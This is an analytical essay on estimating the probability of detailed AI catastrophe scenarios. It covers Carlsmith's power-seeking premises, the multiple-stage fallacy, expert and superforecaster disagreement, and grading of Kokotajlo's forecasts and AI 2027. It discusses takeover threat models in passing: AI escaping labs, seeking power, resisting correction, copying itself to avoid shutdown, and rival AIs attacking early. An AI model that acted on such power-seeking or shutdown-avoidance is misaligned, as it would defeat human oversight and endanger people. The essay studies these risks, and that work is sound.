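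The closest evidence on AI catastrophe itself comes from *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. The experiments measured concern and used headlines, which are much shorter than stories.

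Nobody appears to have published a trial that measures readers' probabilities before and after a full-length story such as *AI 2027*. A useful trial would need at least three groups, with one reading the story, another a plain list of the same events, and the third something unrelated. If probabilities rose more among the list's readers than in the unrelated group, the difference would come from the added detail. Any further rise among the story's readers would come from the way it was told. The researchers would also have to ask for the probability of the general outcome, because a story can alert readers to a danger they had overlooked even if its particular version of events is very unlikely.

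## Putting a probability on a detailed scenario

Someone who has just read a convincing disaster story is likely to overestimate its probability, because a plausible cause makes an outcome seem more likely. The usual correction is to split the story into steps and multiply their probabilities, but doing this carelessly can give a number that is far too low. It is safer to estimate the probability of the harm twice, once without the story and once using it, and compare the results.

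### The procedure

1. Name the broad harm that the story illustrates, and set a date.
2. Estimate its probability from base rates, meaning how often things of this kind happen, before looking at the story's details.
3. List the steps that have to happen for the story to end in that harm.
4. Estimate the probability of each step, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.
5. Multiply these probabilities.
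6. Add the other routes to the same harm.
7. Compare the total with the estimate from base rates, and explain any large gap.

In one story, a foreign state's hackers black out Chicago during a war scare. This is a specific case of a broader harm, a cyberattack anywhere in the world that leaves a million people without power for more than a week by the end of 2036. No such attack is known from the 35 years since Winn Schwartau's 1991 warning. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of at least one event in the next *m* years, after *n* years without any, as m/(n + m + 1). With 35 years behind us and 10 ahead, that is 10/46, or about 22 percent. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every yearly rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so it probably overstates the chance of very rare events.

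The story itself needs four steps. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A state orders an attack on another country's grid | 40% | 40% |
| Its hackers gain control of enough of the grid | 75% | 30% |
| They wreck equipment instead of only switching it off | 50% | 15% |
| Repairs leave a million people without power for over a week | 40% | 6% |

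Chicago and the war scare are missing from the table because the harm does not depend on them.

Other routes lead to the same blackout. Ransomware might spread further than its authors intended, extremists might use AI tools, an employee might sabotage the grid, or someone might tamper with software that many utilities run. If each of these four is also 6 percent likely, and all five routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94⁵, or 27 percent. Adding the five probabilities gives 30 percent, which is too high because it counts futures with two of these attacks twice. If all five routes depended on the same weakness, they would tend to happen in the same futures, and the chance of at least one would be lower than 27 percent.

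The two estimates, 22 and 27 percent, are close enough that neither needs much revision. If the routes had added up to 70 percent, the analyst would have to either lower that estimate or name something that had changed since those 35 quiet years, such as AI that gives unskilled attackers expert help.

Leaving out the other routes amounts to giving them a probability of zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this point to AI, noting that an estimate covering only a sudden catastrophe omits futures in which people gradually and permanently lose control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the probabilities of two routes that both begin with transformative AI and an AI takeover, and end badly because the AI either has the wrong goals or resists correction. The probabilities can be added because the paper defines the routes so that only one can happen.

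### Steps that share a cause

The fourth instruction is the hardest to follow. If a story has eight independent steps, each 80 percent likely, the probability of the whole story is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent.

Now suppose that the steps share a cause, such as incompetent government. In half of the possible worlds governments are incompetent and every step is 95 percent likely, while in the other half every step is 65 percent likely. The average step is still 80 percent likely, but the probability of the story is

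(0.95⁸ + 0.65⁸) / 2 = (0.66 + 0.03) / 2 = 35 percent.

An analyst who estimates each step given the earlier ones will get the same answer without knowing about the two kinds of world. The second step is 83 percent likely once the first has happened. The eighth is 93 percent likely once the first seven have happened, because a world where seven steps have happened very probably has incompetent governments. The usual mistake is to use 80 percent for all eight steps and multiply, which ignores what the earlier steps would have revealed about the governments.

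### Burdensome details and the multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. He has also written influential arguments for discounting detailed stories and against discounting them too much.

*Burdensome Details* advises readers to feel each added detail as a burden and to ask how anyone knows it. One example is a story of nanotechnological war in which China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement. Evidence that such a war could happen does not show that China would start it. The essay suggests measuring improbability in bits, each of which halves the probability. An even chance is one bit and a 1-in-16 chance is four, so the two events together come to five bits, or a 1-in-32 chance. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the analyst still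 has to estimate the second event's probability assuming the first has happened.

Sceptics discount stories about AI in the same way. One reader of a Forecasting Research Institute study argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that we should not make an exception for one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records.

Yudkowsky describes the opposite error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied about 75 percent.

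Yudkowsky blames three habits:

- People do not update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone through.
- They ignore other ways of reaching the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.
- They prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable.

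A single surprise does not discredit a 2 percent forecast. The gap between 25 and 75 percent is better evidence against the forecast, because it suggests that Silver's figures did not account for what four victories would show about Trump's appeal.

Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should reason this way. He had also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people to revive them later, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did depend on the earlier steps, that he had left out other routes because he found them much less likely, and that he wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

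### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe step by step. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he gave probabilities to six premises about what would happen by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, later judged the same premises. Carlsmith reported their May 2023 figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

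| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
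| Some systems seek power against people's wishes and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent, but he did not say in his note which premises had changed. He had already warned that the figure was unstable, because plausible low and high values for the premises produced totals from about 1 to 40 percent.

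The first two premises look much more likely to be true in late 2026 than they did in 2021, because AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks are now in use. If both were certain and nothing else changed, multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four would give about 10 percent.

Yudkowsky's complaint about burdensome details applies only weakly here, because the premises name no company, country or weapon and would cover many different stories. Carlsmith still felt that the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions are usually wrong.

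The multiple-stage fallacy is a more serious problem. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each step about an even chance. Six steps then multiply to about 1.5 percent and three to 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Soares's own probabilities multiplied to 77 percent for a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument and 69 percent for all six premises.

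Carlsmith's three-premise version came to 5 percent again, which is some evidence that the number of steps did not drive his answer. But he admitted that he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also warned that a short list can hide assumptions. In the two-premise argument that Svarc discusses in *Defending Alignment*, the first premise is that AI will become extremely powerful, and the second is that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Someone who gives each premise a 50 percent chance gets 25 percent, perhaps without noticing how much has to go wrong for the second to be true.

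Shared causes matter most for the fourth and fifth premises. Soares thought very few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic and considered revising his probability for the fifth premise. Raising it from 40 to 80 percent would double his overall estimate to about 10 percent.

His general defense is that some predictions do require many separate events, such as someone winning the lottery and soon afterwards being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. When a hidden factor affects several steps, he would make that factor a premise, for example that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

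Carlsmith agreed that his figure was a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that did not fit all six premises. He doubted that such cases accounted for most of the risk, since almost any story of AI takeover includes enormous damage and disempowerment. He also published estimates from twelve reviewers, which ranged from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Soares). Daniel Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44 percent, but he put the total risk at 65 percent. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review, so he probably did not trust the multiplied figure.

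### Many routes to catastrophe

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Kaj Sotala accepts that critics are right to attack a single detailed takeover story, but argues that the harm does not depend on that story. In the standard version, an AI escapes from the laboratory that built it. But its owners might instead release it to make money, or keep it officially confined while following all its advice. A critic who gives escape a 10 percent chance might give commercial release 80 percent, in which case their doubt about escape would hardly matter.

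Soares makes a stronger claim in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), putting the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He thinks survival, rather than ruin, requires many things to go right. Someone has to find a workable strategy, researchers have to solve the technical problems in time, and the organization that reaches AGI first has to behave well. In his comments on Carlsmith, he illustrated this with three conditions for survival that were 50, 75 and 60 percent likely, which together give a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

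Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if some of those conditions failed. Soares concedes in his 2022 post that the conditions are correlated. A society able to meet one is more likely to meet the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities.

Both methods leave out some possible futures. Carlsmith's 5 percent for catastrophe and Soares's illustrative 22.5 percent for survival add up to only 27.5 percent. Anyone who lists the steps to disaster should therefore also list the steps to safety, then work out where the remaining probability belongs.

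Listing many routes to a disaster can also inflate its estimated probability, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If ten independent routes each have a true chance of 1 percent, the chance of at least one happening is about 10 percent. An analyst who finds 1 percent too extreme and assigns each route 5 percent will get about 40 percent.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

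The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in late 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. These figures appear in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

The institute then brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 concerned participants, all experts, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read and argued for eight weeks in spring 2023. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Because the institute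 chose people for their disagreement, the gap does not show how far apart experts and forecasters are in general.

Both groups gave powerful AI roughly a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, major population loss and very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. The groups differed mainly on timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

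Much of the gap comes from the groups' different base rates. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived. Multiplying the steps more carefully cannot resolve that difference. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps, which the concerned group trusted more even though multiplying out the steps tends to give a low probability.

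The superforecasters' estimates for Carlsmith's premises show a smaller gap. Their overall estimate was 1 percent, five times the 0.2 percent in the table. The multiple-stage fallacy may explain the difference, but so may the method, since multiplying a group's medians can give a number that few of its members would accept. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards their view because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he doubted that their record on shorter-term questions showed skill on this one. He also considered his last premise more a matter of ethics than of forecasting.

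### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They argue that none of the three ways to justify a probability works for AI extinction. Past cases do not help because nothing similar has happened. There is also no theory to calculate from, whereas astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts to infer how often large ones hit. The third way is personal judgment, and people's judgments differ by orders of magnitude.

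We can't tell whose judgment to trust from forecasters' records either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the perfect forecaster would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score. Someone could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it. They add that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up the subject, which would push estimates up.

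Carlsmith had answered part of this in 2021. He asked readers to treat his numbers as tentative, but thought them better than a phrase such as "significant risk" because they made disagreement easier to locate. The table supports this. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than he did, and almost all of the disagreement concerned what happens once dangerous AI exists. He also argued that people's actions are bets about the future even when they make no forecast. A government that ignores the risk is acting as though it were small, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives no more support to 0.12 percent than to 20 percent.

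The case against such probabilities is strong when a minister cites "10 percent" as the reason for a costly restriction on AI developers. It is weaker against estimates for individual steps, because some of these can be checked. Both groups in the 2023 study said they would change their minds depending on whether evaluators found, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But participants expected the answer to one of the best such questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

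### What a story is good for

An unlikely scenario can still help readers find a missing step in an argument. When Soares listed what had to go right for humanity to survive, a reader called titotal pointed out that he had never stated one of his main assumptions, that an early AI that turned on people would certainly defeat them. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger then defended that assumption.

Telling a scenario as a story can also show where it is implausible. Carlsmith described to Soares an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before governments stop it by switching off the internet. He thought this would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that it might, but thought an AI was unlikely to be both strong enough to do so much harm and weak enough to lose. This narrowed their dispute about the fifth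 premise to the question of how much AI abilities would grow between one danger and the next.

Other stories raise new questions. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several AIs attack early with poor odds because each fears that a rival will act first. People had usually assumed that a hostile AI would wait until it was sure to win. The scenario suggests that planners should also prepare for failed takeovers that kill millions. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) compares several failures because a remedy for one can make another worse. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies might keep them from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power.

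*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such stories a regular part of risk analysis. One team would write detailed accounts of AI catastrophes, insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and officials would combine the results. The teams would repeat the process so that somebody had imagined more of the possible disasters. The writers and underwriters would work independently, which is sensible because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is badly placed to judge how likely it is.

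Detailed scenarios have a precedent in terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive cesium across Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner and the wind speed. Such details make the scenario less likely, but an insurer needs them to work out which affected buildings and workers it covers.

The request covered only the losses from the bomb, however, not its likelihood. It is therefore a good precedent for estimating the size of an imagined AI disaster but a poor one for estimating its probability, which is the harder part of the proposal. Underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objections would apply to their probability estimates too.

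## Scoring the AI scenarios so far

Daniel Kokotajlo has published two long stories about the near future of AI, and both can now be partly scored. He wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and published *AI 2027* with several colleagues in April 2025. Each story predicts what AI will be able to do and what harm it will cause, and the predictions about harm have been much less accurate.

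### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an imagined history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote one of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He expected events to diverge quickly from his account, and said that anyone who held that against him should produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had turned out better.

In early 2025 a reader scored 35 of the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024 on the scales Arb had used for predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

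| Year described | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Claims | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 18 of 32 (56%) |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** | **35** | **47 of 70 (67%)** |

The reader's total row lists 8 claims as partly right and 6 as wrong, for 33 claims in all, but the columns add up to 9 and 7, for 35. The reader also reported an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2, but the rows above give 1.34 and the mistaken total row would give 1.39. None of these differences changes the verdict that more than half the claims were fully right.

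The essay was least accurate about the most distant year. All seven wrong claims had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo did not miss anything that experts already expected. The reader had the impression that he did better on technical claims than on social ones, but did not count the two kinds separately. The reader also thought he had underestimated what AI would be able to do.

The marks are fairly rough. The reader showed a first version to Eli Lifland, who was then writing *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, and changed several marks afterwards. Other people disputed some of the marks. For example, the reader thought Kokotajlo was wrong to predict that excitement about AI would fade in 2024, but someone else thought he was exactly right.

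In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about the essay for the magazine Asterisk. Kokotajlo said he had asked what the obvious next step was for existing technology. A program that predicts text could become a chatbot, a chatbot could write notes to itself while it worked on a problem, and several such programs could check one another's work. He called these arrangements "bureaucracies", and they closely resemble what developers now call AI agents. He said he had been lucky with the exact years.

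Kokotajlo was wrong about how companies would develop agents. He thought they would train language models on games, starting with the board game Diplomacy, and that by 2026 people would have AI friends who played video games with them. Companies instead trained the models on programming, mathematics and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had overlooked how expensive it is for a model to process video, and how little a company would earn from an AI that plays Minecraft. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but most were late and the shortage got worse.

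### The propaganda that mostly did not come

The main harm in the essay is political. In its version of 2024, Russia and others use language models to produce far more propaganda, and American campaigns train models to write whatever moves opinion in polls. By 2026 most people keep to one of four online territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and payment systems. Western governments are paralyzed, and people say it is a miracle that the United States is not in a civil war.

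Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". AI propaganda appeared, but on a smaller scale than he had feared, and the internet did not divide. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, but many left-wing users stayed. If the split between X and its rival Bluesky had gone further, Kokotajlo would have counted the prediction as a success.

He now thinks he extrapolated too far from the politics of 2021. Technology companies were then moderating political speech in ways that conservatives resented, and he expected AI to strengthen that moderation and increase the backlash. Instead, most of the companies moderated less, and some of their leaders supported Donald Trump. This case fits David Karpf's complaint that forecasters ignore how powerful people will respond to a technology.

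Scott Alexander offered another explanation in an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that human writers already produce anti-vaccine arguments for many different audiences, so a hundred more versions from a chatbot would add little. If he is right, Kokotajlo was correct that AI could write persuasive text cheaply but wrong about the harm, because propagandists already had enough text.

Kokotajlo is not certain that he was wrong about propaganda, because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. He thinks the effect could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he predicted. That uncertainty justifies giving the propaganda claim partial credit, but it doesn't apply to his claim that the internet would divide, which everyone would have noticed. His prediction that Western governments would be paralyzed depended on that division, so the same mistake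 made both claims wrong.

His best prediction about danger was that in 2025 researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain from treachery, that some AIs would do alarming things, and that people would argue about what the results meant. Collier thought this had happened a lot that year.

### *AI 2027* against events

AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own story in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number in the story, it estimated how fast the real world was moving in comparison, with 100 percent meaning that reality was keeping up. Its overall estimate was about 65 percent.

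| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

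The result in the last row affects how the story could end. In the hopeful ending, the leading company uses its few months' lead to make its AI safer. A company with a rival close behind would have less time to do this.

The 65 percent depends on how the authors averaged. Seven of their 15 measures concerned computing power, so they first averaged within each topic to keep one subject from dominating. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75 percent. One important measure is the length of programming task that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time. It was advancing at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of their model, but at 66 percent of the pace on their originally published graph, which contained an error.

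The authors judged most of the story's other descriptions to be on schedule. AI assistants that order food and book trips had appeared but attracted few users, while programmers were relying heavily on coding agents. Some of these successes were easy, as the authors admit. Companies were already training their models to follow a written specification when the story came out, and the forecasts covered only a short period. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, estimated that reality was about a month behind the story's predictions for mid-2025, which is a large delay for predictions made only about four months ahead.

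An independent tracker follows 53 of the story's predictions. By spring 2026 its maker had sorted them as follows:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Only the 14 confirmed predictions, 26 percent of the total, clearly count as right. The first three groups add up to 27, or 51 percent, but that includes predictions that are on track and have not come true yet.

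The tracker's maker noticed that the story's risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The best example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself. It came about a year early, since the story does not describe an AI with comparable hacking skills until early 2027. Meanwhile, most of the tracker's capability predictions were running late.

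Wording may partly explain this pattern. A benchmark score has to reach an exact number by a date, whereas a claim that AI is becoming good at hacking is easier to confirm. Of the four components, finding security flaws belongs under capability, because it is an ability to cause harm. The large harms in the story come later, so its early success with hacking does not show that its forecasts of those harms are right.

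### The later gradings

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the story again in August and put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace, with 75 percent as a working figure. The rise from 65 percent is partly due to a change of method, because the new calculation leaves out the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions and some predictions about computing power.

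In the story's chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI research into one national effort and concentrates its chips at a single site. The authors found no sign of this and called the chapter more of a miss. The story was closer on the gap between the US and China, which it puts at about six months. The authors estimated about four.

Their largest numerical error was about how much AI is on people's minds. The survey they used to measure this showed no increase. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they wrote that AI seems to be on people's minds much more than a year earlier, and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They may be right, but they chose the survey in advance, so the prediction should still count as wrong.

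The newest grading covers only one measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from this that AI was making progress happen 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

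The story was closer to the truth than the model its authors built to improve on it. The most aggressive version of that model gave a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. If METR's estimate is right, the Brier score for that forecast is at least (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92, which is close to the worst possible score of 1.

### Median, most likely year or fast case

People disagree about whether *AI 2027* has been wrong so far, partly because they disagree about what its dates mean. *AI 2027* describes its story as a best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in 2024. By publication, 2027 was only the team's most likely year, and they added a note saying so in November 2025. Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, called it an "80th percentile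 fast scenario" in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten.

A forecaster's most likely year can be well before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI, meaning AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all mental work, these chances of arriving:

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | After 2029, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 45% |

The most likely year for AGI is 2027, but the median is 2029. A story that puts AGI in 2027 would have a 20 percent chance of getting the year right and a 70 percent chance of being too early.

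The verdict on the 65 percent pace therefore depends on what the story's dates represented. If they were medians, events should have run faster about as often as slower, and running a third slower would count against the forecast. If they were the most likely dates, the authors should have expected some delay. If the story was faster than 80 percent of the futures they considered possible, a 65 percent pace was an ordinary result, and a 100 percent pace would have been mildly surprising.

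The last reading is the hardest to refute, which is convenient for the authors, but Alexander published it at the launch, so he did not invent it to excuse a miss. It is fairest to score each dated claim as written and the authors' stated probabilities separately.

The title made this confusion likely. Lifland thinks it led people to focus on the date more than he and his co-authors had anticipated. When they published new forecasts at the end of 2025, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". They complained in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several newspapers had compared their old most likely year with their new medians, but conceded that they had not made the old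 medians easy to find.

Their forecasts lengthened during 2025 and shortened in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The "superhuman AI researcher" is the same idea for research, compared with a team of the world's best human researchers.

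| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The figures before November are medians. The later forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The authors had not made this assumption clearly or consistently before August.

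These are large changes for 19 months. In his AXRP interview, released in August, Lifland said he thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In November the authors' estimates for a nearly identical milestone ranged from 35 to 65 percent. A 50 percent forecast will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by the end of 2027, while a 20 percent forecast will score 0.64 if it does and 0.04 if it does not. Anyone scoring these forecasts should therefore record the date of every probability, or the authors could later point to whichever forecast did best.

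People disagree about how much the METR estimate shows. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that there are many skeptics. Scoring *AI 2027* today can't settle this disagreement, because the burst of AI self-improvement in its scenario is not due until next year.

### Election deepfakes

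A deepfake is a realistic AI-made recording of something that never happened. In 2018 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned in *Deep Fakes* that someone could release a damaging fake just before a vote, early enough for it to spread but too late for the victim to disprove it. That year Senator Marco Rubio said that an enemy once needed aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons to threaten the United States, but that a convincing fake video might now be enough to throw the country into crisis.

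Some researchers bet on a more exact question, whether a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it, by the end of 2018. None did. The 2020 presidential election also passed without an important deepfake, although there was plenty of other false information.

Chesney and Citron's story came true in Slovakia in 2023, when a fake recording spread two days before the parliamentary election. In it, a party leader, Michal Šimečka, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. His party finished second. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, and the party that won had been ahead in many polls. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary, which Biden won easily.

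Many people expected a flood of such fakes in 2024, when a large share of the world's population voted. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from that year's elections compiled by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that someone without AI could have made similar material cheaply, often for a few hundred dollars.

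The sample includes only known deepfakes, so it misses any that fooled everyone. It is better evidence about what the known fakes were like than about how many fakes there were. Still, a hidden fake that decided a national election would probably have attracted investigators.

### Plainer forecasts about AI

Kokotajlo's two stories look less exceptional beside other forecasts from the same period. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following edition. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, which is 48 percent fully right, or 57 percent with half credit for the partly right ones. On the same measures, Kokotajlo's 35 claims score 54 and 67 percent, although he was looking up to three years ahead.

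This comparison flatters Kokotajlo for two reasons. Some of his claims were easier than those in the report, whose makers choose claims that are open to dispute. Also, people checked his essay so carefully because it was already famous for being right. He wrote it for a workshop that invited others to write similar stories, and a fair test would score all of them. A few would probably have done well by luck, and readers would remember those.

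At the start of 2025, an AI Digest survey asked people to predict that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track something like the *AI 2027* worldview. Respondents expected a best year-end score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the actual figure was 81 percent. Their prediction for the leading AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual total. Like *AI 2027*, they were too optimistic about the benchmark, but they were much further off on revenue.

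In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found three of his main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would fall far behind. That error matters to his larger argument, in which the United States keeps a lead over China by guarding its best models.

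The record of these forecasts gives little reason to think that storytelling made anyone less accurate about AI's abilities. Kokotajlo and the survey's respondents both had current trends to extend, and he extended them well. Forecasting harm also requires predicting how governments, companies and voters will react, and trends in computing power help little with that.

### The marks

The table separates claims about progress from claims about harm and danger. It leaves out predictions that do not fit the four components, such as the chip shortage, and the numbers in *AI 2027* that its authors graded by pace. The deepfake warnings are less than fifteen years old, so both columns show today's mark for them.

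Some claims in *AI 2027* are not scored here because they are not yet due, though several are close. *AI 2027* forecasts that by the end of 2026, 10,000 people will have protested against AI in Washington, the job market for junior programmers will be in turmoil and the stock market will have risen 30 percent over the year. It sets China's theft of an American model and the burst of AI self-improvement in 2027, and the deaths of almost everyone in 2030.

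Claims about progress scored 80 percent of the available marks. Claims about harm scored 40 percent when judged at their own dates and 45 percent when judged today, compared with 31 and 42 percent for the older warnings. There were only five claims about progress, so one different verdict would change that score by up to 20 points. But the gap between progress and harm matches the impression of the reader who marked Kokotajlo's essay in 2025.

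| Claim | Component | Difficulty | Marks (own date / 2026) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress** | | | | |
| 2021 essay: AI companies earn back training costs within about a year, 2023 | Use | 4 | 2 / 2 | OpenAI's yearly revenue passed $2 billion |
| 2021 essay: AIs improve by running longer before they answer, 2025 | Capability | 4 | 2 / 2 | Now standard practice |
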